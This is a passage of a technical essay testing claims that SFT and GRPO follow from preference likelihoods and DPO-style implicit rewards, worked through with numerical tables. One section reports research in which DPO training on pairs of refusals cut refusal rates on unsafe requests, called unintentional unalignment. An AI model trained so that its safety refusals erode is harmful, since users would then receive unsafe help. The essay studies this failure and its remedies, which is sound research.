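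The shortage of samples also changes the update. If A is the demonstration and none of the 100 samples is A, the choice probability is $500/(500 + 50) = 0.91$. The demonstration's coefficient drops to 0.09, while SFT's stays at 1. Training on the demonstration therefore nearly stops, although the policy produces A only half the time.

If $\beta$ is not 1, neither repair gives SFT. The average of $u^\beta$ over the reference is $\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)^\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)^{1-\beta}$, which varies with $\theta$, so the denominator also contributes a gradient. A flexible enough policy makes the choice probabilities match the frequencies of the demonstrations. This policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, p_{\text{data}}^{1/\beta}$ when the choice is from all outputs, and to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-1/\beta}\, p_{\text{data}}^{1/\beta}$ when the alternatives are a large number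 of reference samples.

| $\beta$ | Reference probability of A | Fitted probability of A, choice from all outputs | Fitted probability of A, choice against reference samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 |

SFT gives 0.75 in every row. The last row matters most, because DPO usually runs with a small $\beta$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the ratios have little influence on the choice, so only a very large ratio can explain why demonstrators chose A three times as often as B. A single objective that used the same reward for demonstrations and rankings would have to set $\beta = 1$ for both.

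Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) use the case where the denominator does not drop out. In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, they maximise the probability of choosing the demonstration from all possible outputs, scoring each output by the policy's log-probability divided by a temperature. The temperature corresponds to $1/\beta$ with a uniform reference. At a temperature of 1, the denominator is 1 and the method is SFT. At other temperatures, they estimate the denominator from the base model's samples, and training lowers the probability of those samples. In one experiment, they told the base model to be an unhelpful assistant so that the samples would be bad answers.

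On seven general benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 62.8 with this method and 61.8 with SFT on the same demonstrations. SPIN, an earlier method that applies the DPO loss with the demonstration as winner and one of the model's own outputs as loser, averaged 57.8, mostly because it scored poorly on an instruction-following test. Guo and colleagues note that earlier successes with SPIN started from a model already trained with SFT. Treating a demonstration as a choice can therefore lead to a different algorithm with different results, but only when the sum over alternatives contributes to the gradient, which it does not in SFT.

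### The proof through implicit rewards

Wang, Cheng and colleagues made a more careful attempt to connect SFT with preferences. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (NeurIPS 2025) sets out to prove that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward, the kind that DPO learns.

They start from imitation. The aim is a policy that behaves as much like the expert as possible, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. They measure the difference from the expert with an f-divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). One can write any f-divergence as a maximum over an auxiliary function. Wang and colleagues take the negative of that function, call it $r$, and treat it as a reward. After they exchange the order of minimum and maximum, the inner problem is penalised RL with reward $r$. Its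 known solution ties $r$ to the log-ratio of policy and reference. The outer problem is then

$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[-f^*(-r)\right] - V(s_0)$$

where $f^*$, the convex conjugate, depends on the divergence, and $V(s_0)$ is the best penalised reward available from the prompt. For total variation they use $f^*(t) = t$, which turns the first term into the expert's average reward. Substituting the log-ratio cancels $V(s_0)$ and leaves $\beta \log \pi_\theta$ plus terms they treat as constants. That is the SFT objective.

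For whole outputs, $V(s_0)$ equals $\beta \log \sum_\tau \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, so it acts as the denominator in a choice model. The objective is $\beta$ times the large-$N$ limit of choosing against reference samples, improved by dividing the reward by $\beta$ before exponentiating. This makes $\beta$ cancel, so the result is SFT for any positive $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues exponentiate the reward directly, so their formula needs $\beta = 1$.

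The step that uses total variation has a gap. The conjugate of total variation is $t$ only when $t$ lies between −½ and ½, and is infinite elsewhere, so the reward must stay within those bounds. Wang and colleagues keep a restriction on $r$ when they exchange the minimum and maximum, but then drop it. In the two-answer example, with 75% of demonstrations giving A, an even reference and $\beta = 1$, minimising total variation plus the penalty gives A a probability of 0.731, whereas SFT gives 0.75. The first figure is lower because the bounded reward can change the odds by a factor of at most $e$.

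Without the bounds, the same algebra corresponds to a "divergence" that is zero when the policy matches the expert exactly and infinite otherwise. SFT still solves the problem of matching the expert exactly while staying as close to the reference as that allows. This is also consistent with their observation that the reference has no effect during SFT, since the requirement to match the expert exactly already determines the policy.

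The proof also assumes that the starting policy is optimal for some initial reward, that the policy remains optimal for the current reward throughout training, and that the value after the final token is constant. It connects SFT to the log-ratio reward, and through that reward to DPO, but it doesn't pair a demonstration with a rejected response. It also doesn't include a ranked list, a group of rollouts or GRPO.

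The two objectives can also conflict even though they share a form of reward. When Wang and colleagues split their data into four parts and alternated SFT with DPO, each return to SFT undid much of the progress. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a model judges answers to instructions, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 8.1% to 4.6%, then from 11.9% to 4.8%, then from 13.3% to 5.1%. They suspect that alternating would work better on tasks where the demonstrations are closer to optimal, since SFT assumes that its data are optimal.

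### Whether the demonstration is optimal

Zhang and colleagues make that assumption an axiom. Taken strictly, it means that no other trajectory has a higher reward than the demonstration. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, this is the limit in which the demonstrator becomes perfectly rational, and the demonstration implies only that $r(\tau^*) \geq r(\tau)$ for every $\tau$. If the reward is the log-ratio, an untrained policy already satisfies these constraints, because it equals the reference and every reward is zero, so strict optimality would give SFT no reason to change the policy. The SFT objective matches a demonstrator who chooses with some randomness but picks higher-reward trajectories more often.

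Such a demonstrator need not be an expert. Jeon and colleagues derive the random choice rule from a person who *satisfices*, settling for a reward that is on average within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a smaller constant in front of the reward, which gives a way to allow for careless work. With an even reference and $\beta = 0.5$, demonstrations that split 3 to 1 produce a policy that splits 9 to 1, on the assumption that many of the minority answers were slips. SFT instead reproduces the mixture in its data, including the slips.

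Prompts with several good answers cause a different problem. Suppose that 60% of demonstrators give the right answer, spread evenly over four wordings (15% each), and 40% give the same wrong answer in the same words. A choice model with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$ then assigns the wrong answer the highest reward, 0.98 above each right one, because it treats frequency as a measure of quality. The SFT policy accurately describes what people wrote but is a misleading record of what they preferred.

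DPPO's demonstrations come largely from other models. According to Zhang and colleagues, a teacher model such as InternVL 3.5 writes reference solutions for the cases that prove hard in the RL phase. For the general video data, Qwen3VL-Plus writes questions and answers, and InternVL3.5-38B answers each question twice. The team keeps a pair if the two models agree. If InternVL's two answers match each other but differ from Qwen's, the team uses InternVL's answer instead. Two models also score the samples of the robot's weak skills and vote on which to keep, and people check a random selection.

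These steps probably remove many errors, but two models that agree may share a mistake. The Pelican-VL report also lists raw trajectories from the RL phase among the SFT data. If those include failed attempts, some of the demonstrations are not optimal in any sense.

The voting does express a preference, since it accepts some candidates and rejects others. But SFT trains only on the accepted candidates, so its loss is the same as if none had been rejected.

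### Training on the winners of comparisons

Treating a demonstration as a preference fits best when each demonstration actually won a comparison. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) analyse this case in *Preference learning made easy*. A model produces two answers to a prompt, a judge picks one, and SFT trains the model on the winners. Zhang and Ranganath measure success by win rate, the chance that the judge prefers the new model's answer to one from the original model.

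Call an answer's chance of beating a random answer from the original model its average preference. SFT on winners aims for a policy proportional to the original probability times the average preference. Its win rate is

$$0.5 + 2\,\text{Var}(\text{average preference})$$

where the variance runs over the original model's answers and, with many prompts, is averaged over them. A model whose answers are all equally good cannot improve this way, because there is nothing to select. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that the win rate stays below 1 whenever the model has at least three possible answers to a prompt.

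No policy may be able to reach a win rate of 1, so it is more informative to measure how far a policy's win rate is from the best achievable one. In one of their examples, the original model gives answers A, B and C in the ratio 4:3:2. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7, and A to C with probability 0.778.

| | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.500 |
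| SFT on winners | 0.529 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.524 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.595 |

SFT achieves about a quarter of the possible gain, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. B wins half its comparisons, so it appears among the winners as often as before. The dataset records that B won but not what it beat, so a narrow win over C counts the same in the likelihood as a win over A.

Stricter selection helps. Zhang and Ranganath extend the formula to any filter and find that the gain equals the covariance between an answer's chance of passing and its average preference, divided by the overall pass rate. In the example, a filter that passed only A would bring SFT to the maximum of 0.595. The quality of the resulting policy therefore depends heavily on the selection before SFT, which the SFT objective does not represent.

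Despite this limit, SFT was not the weakest method in practice. Zhang and Ranganath found that, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, SFT performed about as their theory predicted. RL from human feedback has a much higher theoretical optimum but fell far short of it, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of optimising the RL objective.

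## The policy's log-ratio treated as a reward

In the ranking case, Zhang and colleagues score each trajectory by the policy's log-ratio to the reference. That formula is derived from an ordinary reward, and it depends on the conditions of that derivation.

### From the reward to the best policy and back

The optimum of penalised RL, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, rearranges to $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$.

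Outputs A, B and C from the earlier example show the effect of the last term. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the first column gives the true rewards.

| Output | True reward | Reference | Optimal policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.405 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.405 |
| B | 2.000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 1.307 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.693 |
| All others | 1.895 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.105 |

Here $\log Z = 2$, and every log-ratio is the true reward minus 2. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the 2 has no effect on it. In the Plackett–Luce model the 2 multiplies every exponential by $e^2$, which then cancels in each choice:

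$$\frac{1.5e^2}{1.5e^2 + e^2 + 0.5e^2}\times\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 0.5e^2}\times\frac{0.5e^2}{0.5e^2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use this cancellation to extend DPO from pairs to lists.

*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that the formula loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt form a group. If the reference gives every output a positive probability, each group contains exactly one reward function that is the log-ratio of some policy, the one for which $Z = 1$.

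However, this result depends on the penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of size $\alpha$. By the same algebra, the reward is then $\alpha\log\pi^*$ plus a constant, which no longer involves the reference policy. For the policy in the table and $\alpha = 1$, the probability that A beats C becomes $0.30/0.35 = 0.86$ instead of 0.75. With neither penalty nor bonus, the optimal policy produces only the highest-reward outputs, and no finite log-ratio matches the reward. This is the case for the versions of GRPO that drop the KL term, although DPPO keeps it.

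### A reward at the optimum, a model during training

The derivation equates the reward with the log-ratio of $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for that reward, to the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ with the current policy $\pi_\theta$. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals the reference, so the log-ratio is zero for every output, whatever the true rewards are.

The substitution makes sense if the log-ratio is a statistical model of the reward, with $\theta$ as its parameters. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes its method (DPO) as fitting an implicit reward whose optimal policy is $\pi_\theta$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single DPO update raises the probability of a response when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy.

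On this reading, the log-ratio is an estimate of whatever determines people's preferences, not the thing itself, and it leads to the right policy only under several conditions.

### Preferences that follow the choice model

Suppose judges prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the score differences around it must sum to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. DPO would then predict even odds for every pair and leave the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged from the reference policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, note that the Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles by assumption.

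Rankings can also be noisier than the model accounts for. Wu and colleagues list near-ties, inconsistent annotators, and errors in the reward model that produced the order as causes. They make the loss more conservative by mixing in the loss for the ranking that is least likely under the current policy, which is the list sorted from lowest score to highest.

Rankings from a program have the opposite problem, because they lack the randomness that the Plackett–Luce model uses to infer how far apart the rewards are. If three rollouts have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, a judge who followed the model with these scores would put them in that order only 31% of the time, while a program that sorts by reward would always do so. Zhang and colleagues score rollouts by fixed rules, which combine a task reward with a check that the output contains a reasoning trace and a final answer, so a ranking built from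 those scores has this problem.

### Coverage of the relevant responses

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B 50% of the time each and never produces C. Judges compare A with B and find them equally good. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the reference minimises it, but so does a policy that produces A and B 5% of the time each and C the other 90%. Penalised RL would never lead to the second policy, because that policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

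Song and colleagues formalize this weakness in a theorem. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays below some bound for *every* policy $\pi$, whereas online RL needs the bound only for policies near the reference. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a bound usually exists, but it can be too large to help. For example, if the reference gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, so the ratio can reach about $10^{301}$.

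The reference policy should also resemble the source of the compared answers. When that source is an unknown model, *Direct Preference Optimization* first fine-tunes a reference policy on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch.

### A policy class that contains the optimum

The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution, but a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, so it may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, with each pair weighted by the number of times it appears in the comparison data.

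The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits the difference of 1 between their rewards, which gives $\theta = 1$ when $\beta = 1$.

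| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| Penalised RL on the true reward | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the expected reward, even though the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this happens for large $\beta$, and the calculation above shows that it also happens at $\beta = 1$.

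Whether a separate reward model is safer depends on which model is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RL with a learned reward does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class can't express the optimal policy. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO can still reach the optimum, but RL with the learned reward may miss it.

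### Comparison within one prompt

The constant $\beta\log Z$ cancels only when comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has two answers, both with reward 5, and another has two answers with rewards 1 and 0. If the reference policy gives each answer probability 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy keeps the first prompt's answers at 0.5, so both log-ratios are 0. For the second prompt, it gives the better answer probability 0.731, so that answer's log-ratio is 0.38. The implicit reward therefore ranks an answer with reward 1 above two answers with reward 5.

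GRPO forms each group from a single prompt, so its rankings meet this condition, but a list that mixed a robot's attempts at different tasks would violate it.

### Outcomes that the policy controls

When a language model writes text, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so the policy alone determines the probability of each trajectory. A robot's next state also depends on chance events in its surroundings, so the reward-tilted distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ may assign trajectories probabilities that no policy can produce.

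Suppose a robot can either grasp an object or wait. Half of its grasps succeed. A successful grasp earns a reward of 1, while a failed grasp or waiting earns 0. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

| Trajectory | Reward | Reference | Tilted by reward | Best available policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, success | 1 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.311 |
| Grasp, failure | 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.311 |
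| Wait | 0 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.378 |

In the tilted distribution 73% of grasps succeed, but the robot cannot change the odds that a grasp succeeds. The best it can do is grasp more often, 62% of the time. Successful and failed grasps then have the same log-ratio, 0.219, because they contain the same action and the environment's probabilities cancel. The implicit reward therefore reflects the average result of grasping, not whether a particular grasp succeeded. If someone ranks a success above a failure, the model gives that preference a probability of one half for every $\theta$, so the comparison has no effect on training.

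The condition holds for Zhang and colleagues' training. Their data consist of questions about images and video, including multiple-choice items and requests to locate objects, and the model outputs text. The condition would fail for a robot learning from its own physical attempts.

### Rankings that never vary

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what happens when A beats B every time. The Bradley–Terry probability of a win is below 1 for any finite difference in score, so the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows. The optimal policy therefore gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty behind the derivation no longer constrains the policy, because an infinite difference divided by $\beta$ is still infinite.

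Small samples produce the same result. If judges truly prefer A 80% of the time, A has a one-in-three chance of winning five comparisons out of five. With one comparison per pair, as in many preference datasets, the observed rate is always 0 or 1.

Azar and colleagues propose a variant, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), with a finite target for the gap. The table gives the probability of A at the optimum when there are two possible answers and the reference policy gives them equal probability.

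| Method | Share of comparisons A won | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

They also suggest why RL with a separate reward model suffers less. The ideal reward model would also need infinite scores, but developers regularise these models, which keeps the scores moderate and the penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

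The problem carries over to lists that a program has sorted. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fall by the same factor from each rollout to the next in the list. For three rollouts, the ranking has a probability of 0.82 when the factor is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100, and the likelihood keeps rising as the factor grows. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, penalised RL would instead settle at a factor of 1.11 between the first two rollouts and 2.46 between the last two.

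These limits apply to a policy that can set every probability freely and is trained indefinitely. A network shares parameters across prompts, and its training usually stops early, so it is likely to become overconfident but assign few probabilities of exactly zero.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The ranking likelihood constrains only the ratios between the listed outputs' probabilities. If the policy in the first table cut the probabilities of A, B and C to a tenth of their values, to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.005, the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C would still have a probability of ⅓. The total probability of all other outputs would rise from 0.45 to 0.945, but the objective would not change.

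In training, the loss can fall while the preferred responses become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one pair. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

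| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (lower case) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The drop is harmless when the gains go to another spelling of the same answer, but in three of these rows some of the gains went to answers with the opposite meaning.

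Their explanation rests on how a language model scores tokens. The model multiplies an internal vector for the context by a fixed-length vector for each token, so an update that changes the context vector moves many tokens at once. In a one-dimensional example that reproduces the effect, the token vectors are −1 for No, −2 for Never and +1 for Yes, and training can change only the context number $h$. Training the model to prefer No to Never increases $h$, because −1 is greater than −2, and Yes gains the most from that increase.

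| Increase in $h$ | No | Never | Yes | Probability that No beats Never ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.011 | 0.460 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.864 | 0.88 |

If the policy could adjust each token's score separately, an update on this one pair would raise the probability of "No". It falls instead because the tokens' scores depend on shared parameters and the objective depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios.

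Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from the model's internal vectors and used it to sort the response pairs in real preference data. Training on the most similar pairs made the preferred responses much less likely, while training on the least similar pairs made them more likely. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the effect.

This can make a model less safe. In another experiment, they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

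Other studies suggest that the decline persists. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept losing it in each of the next three.

Song and colleagues argue that a decline in the probability of the dataset's answers is not always a fault, because if all those answers are mediocre, a good policy should make them rarer. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the token numbers measured quality and the data compared a poor answer with a worse one. The same update would then move probability to a good answer that was not in the dataset. Whether displacement helps depends on where the probability goes, which the network's geometry determines and the ranking likelihood does not.

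A common remedy is to add an SFT term, $\lambda\log\pi_\theta$ of the preferred answer, to the DPO objective. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the probability of "No" stops falling at 0.76, where the SFT term raises it as much as the comparison lowers it. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate further.

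The problem also appears with full rankings. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on groups of images made from the same prompt, using a loss derived from the Plackett–Luce model and the implicit reward. The likelihood of the top-ranked image fell, though more slowly than that of the bottom-ranked one, and image quality suffered. They added a term that fits the top image directly, as SFT does for text. The ranking case of the proposed objective therefore needed an extra term close to its demonstration case.

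### GRPO's reward comes from outside the policy

In DPPO's RL phase, a rule scores each rollout, and a correct answer gets the same reward however the policy changes, although its advantage can vary with the rest of the group. By contrast, the answer's implicit reward changes with every update to the policy.

The implicit reward also could not do the external reward's job. Its average over the policy's own samples is

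$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right] = \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the policy's log-ratio is used as its reward, subtracting the usual KL penalty leaves exactly zero for every policy, so there is nothing to maximise. Freezing the log-ratio during training does not help, because the best policy for the frozen reward is the policy that produced it. All the information about which answers are good must come from the recorded preference order.

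If penalised RL on a fixed external reward reached its optimum, the log-ratio would equal that reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPPO gives no reason to expect its policy to reach that optimum. Its RL phase ends when progress stalls, and a task on which every attempt fails counts as stalled, even though the policy has learned nothing from the rewards about which answer would have succeeded.

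## Whether the likelihood of a ranking gives the GRPO update

Zhang and colleagues end their derivation by asserting that the Plackett–Luce likelihood of a group of rollouts, scored by their implicit rewards, recovers GRPO. This is true only if rewards matter only through the ranking they produce and the gradient of the ranking likelihood matches GRPO's up to a constant factor. Computing the coefficient that each method gives each rollout tests both conditions.

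### The gradient of the ranking likelihood

Number the rollouts from best to worst and write $s_i$ for the implicit reward of rollout $i$. The log-likelihood of the ranking is

$$\log P = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(s_k - \log\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

The score $s_i$ appears once with a plus sign, at the pick that puts rollout $i$ in its place. It also appears inside the logarithm for that pick and for every earlier one, because rollout $i$ was still available then. Differentiating each of those logarithms gives $p_i^{(m)}$, the model's probability of choosing rollout $i$ at pick $m$ from the rollouts that remain. The derivative with respect to $s_i$ is therefore

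$$c_i = 1 - \sum_{m=1}^{i} p_i^{(m)}$$

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio whose denominator does not depend on $\theta$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore $\beta\sum_i c_i \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$, in which rollout $i$ has the coefficient $\beta c_i$. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a training method discussed below.

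When training starts, the policy equals the reference and all the scores are zero. With four rollouts, each remaining rollout has a 1/4 chance of being chosen at the first pick, 1/3 at the second, 1/2 at the third, and 1 at the last.

| Rank | Calculation | $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 − 1 | −1.08 |

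Like GRPO's advantages, these coefficients sum to zero, because every pick adds 1 for the chosen rollout and subtracts probabilities that sum to 1. But the worst rollout's coefficient is larger in absolute value than the best one's, because Plackett–Luce builds the ranking from the top and every pick before the last subtracts from the worst rollout's coefficient.

### Two groups with the same ranking

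Suppose four rollouts, A to D, earn rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. In another group the rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The ranking likelihood gives both groups the same coefficients because the order is the same, but GRPO gives them different coefficients.

| Rollout | Likelihood, either group (times $\beta$) | GRPO, rewards 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | GRPO, rewards 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
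| B | 0.42 | 0.88 | −0.32 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.88 | −0.57 |
| D | −1.08 | −1.10 | −0.82 |

Rollout B ranks second in both groups. In the first group, it is nearly as good as the best attempt, and its GRPO coefficient is positive. In the second, it is little better than a failure, and its reward of 0.2 is below the group mean of 0.325, so its GRPO coefficient is negative. The likelihood's coefficient for B is positive in both groups.

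The GRPO update is therefore not a function of rank. Changing $\beta$ or the learning rate cannot correct a difference of sign, because both are positive. A different ranking model would not help either, because any likelihood that depends only on the order of the rollouts and the policy's scores must treat these two groups alike.

The two methods can still agree by coincidence. If the rewards are about 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, dividing the likelihood's coefficients at equal scores by 0.69 gives GRPO's advantages. That spacing comes from the fractions 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 in the choice model, and there is no reason to expect a rule that scores a robot's answers to produce it.

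Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages the same. The ranking stays the same under a much larger set of changes, namely any that preserve order. If a group has only two distinct rewards, every order-preserving change is a shift and a positive rescaling, so the advantages stay the same too. The conflict can therefore arise only when a group has at least three distinct rewards. DPPO's rules can produce such groups because they score distance estimates and output format as well as correct answers.

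### Coefficients that shrink as the policy learns

The likelihood's coefficients depend on the policy's scores, while GRPO's advantages depend only on rewards. For a single pair, if the preferred rollout's implicit reward exceeds the other's by $\Delta$, the preferred rollout's coefficient is $\beta(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$.

| Gap in implicit reward | Likelihood coefficient of the preferred rollout (times $\beta$) | GRPO advantage |
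|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 |

Once the policy has moved well towards the preferred rollout, maximising the likelihood barely changes the policy further. GRPO still gives that rollout the same weight whenever it is sampled alongside a worse one. Learning under GRPO also slows as the policy improves, but because fewer groups contain both a correct and an incorrect answer. If the policy answers a question correctly 98% of the time, only about 4% of its groups of two contain a failure, and the other groups give no signal.

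In longer rankings, the scores also change the relative weights that the likelihood gives the rollouts. Recall the three outputs A, B and C, whose ratios to the reference are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and suppose now that only A is correct. With $\beta = 1$, the model ranks A first with probability 0.5, B with 0.33 and C with 0.17. If we use only the likelihood that A comes first, the coefficients are +0.5, −0.33 and −0.17. This pushes B down twice as hard as C, because B's ratio to the reference is twice C's. GRPO's advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so it pushes B and C down equally.

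### Right-or-wrong rewards

The closest true statement to this claim concerns rewards of 0 and 1. Writing a likelihood for these rewards first requires a rule for ties, because Zhang and colleagues define the ranking as a strict order, and rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 don't put a group in strict order.

If all four rollouts failed, breaking ties at random would give them coefficients of 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, although nothing distinguishes them. The alternative is to leave tied rollouts unordered and add up the probabilities of every ranking that puts the correct rollouts above the incorrect ones. For a group that is all correct or all incorrect, every ranking qualifies, so the total probability is 1 and the gradient is zero. GRPO also gives such a group no signal.

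When the rollouts in a mixed group have equal scores, the admissible rankings are equally likely, and each rollout's coefficient is its average over those rankings. If two of four rollouts are correct, each correct rollout ranks first in half of the admissible rankings and second in the other half, so its coefficient is the average of 0.75 and 0.42.

| Correct out of 4 | Likelihood: correct, incorrect (times $\beta$) | GRPO: correct, incorrect | Likelihood ÷ GRPO (times $\beta$) |
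|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | +0.58, −0.58 | +1.00, −1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | +0.36, −1.08 | +0.58, −1.73 | 0.63 |

Within each row, the likelihood's coefficients are a positive multiple of GRPO's, so the two updates are parallel if we ignore length. This has little to do with ranking. At equal scores, both methods give all correct rollouts one coefficient and all incorrect rollouts another, and each method's coefficients sum to zero. Those two properties fix the ratio between the coefficients, so any method that has them is parallel to GRPO on such a group. Subtracting the group mean from each reward is one such method. When only one rollout is correct, it gives exactly the likelihood's coefficients before the factor $\beta$, which are +0.75 and −0.25 for a group of four.

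Bay and Yearick put GRPO's side of the comparison in a compact form. Let $k$ of the $G$ rollouts be correct. Write $\bar g_+$ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts, $\bar g_-$ for the average over the incorrect ones, and $S$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Then, ignoring length, clipping and the KL term,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i) = S\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad S = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

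The proof adds up the rollouts' contributions. Each correct rollout has advantage $(1 - k/G)/S$, so the $k$ correct rollouts together contribute $k(G-k)/(GS)$ times $\bar g_+$. The incorrect rollouts contribute the same amount times $-\bar g_-$. Dividing by $G$ makes the coefficient in both terms $k(G-k)/(G^2S) = S^2/S = S$.

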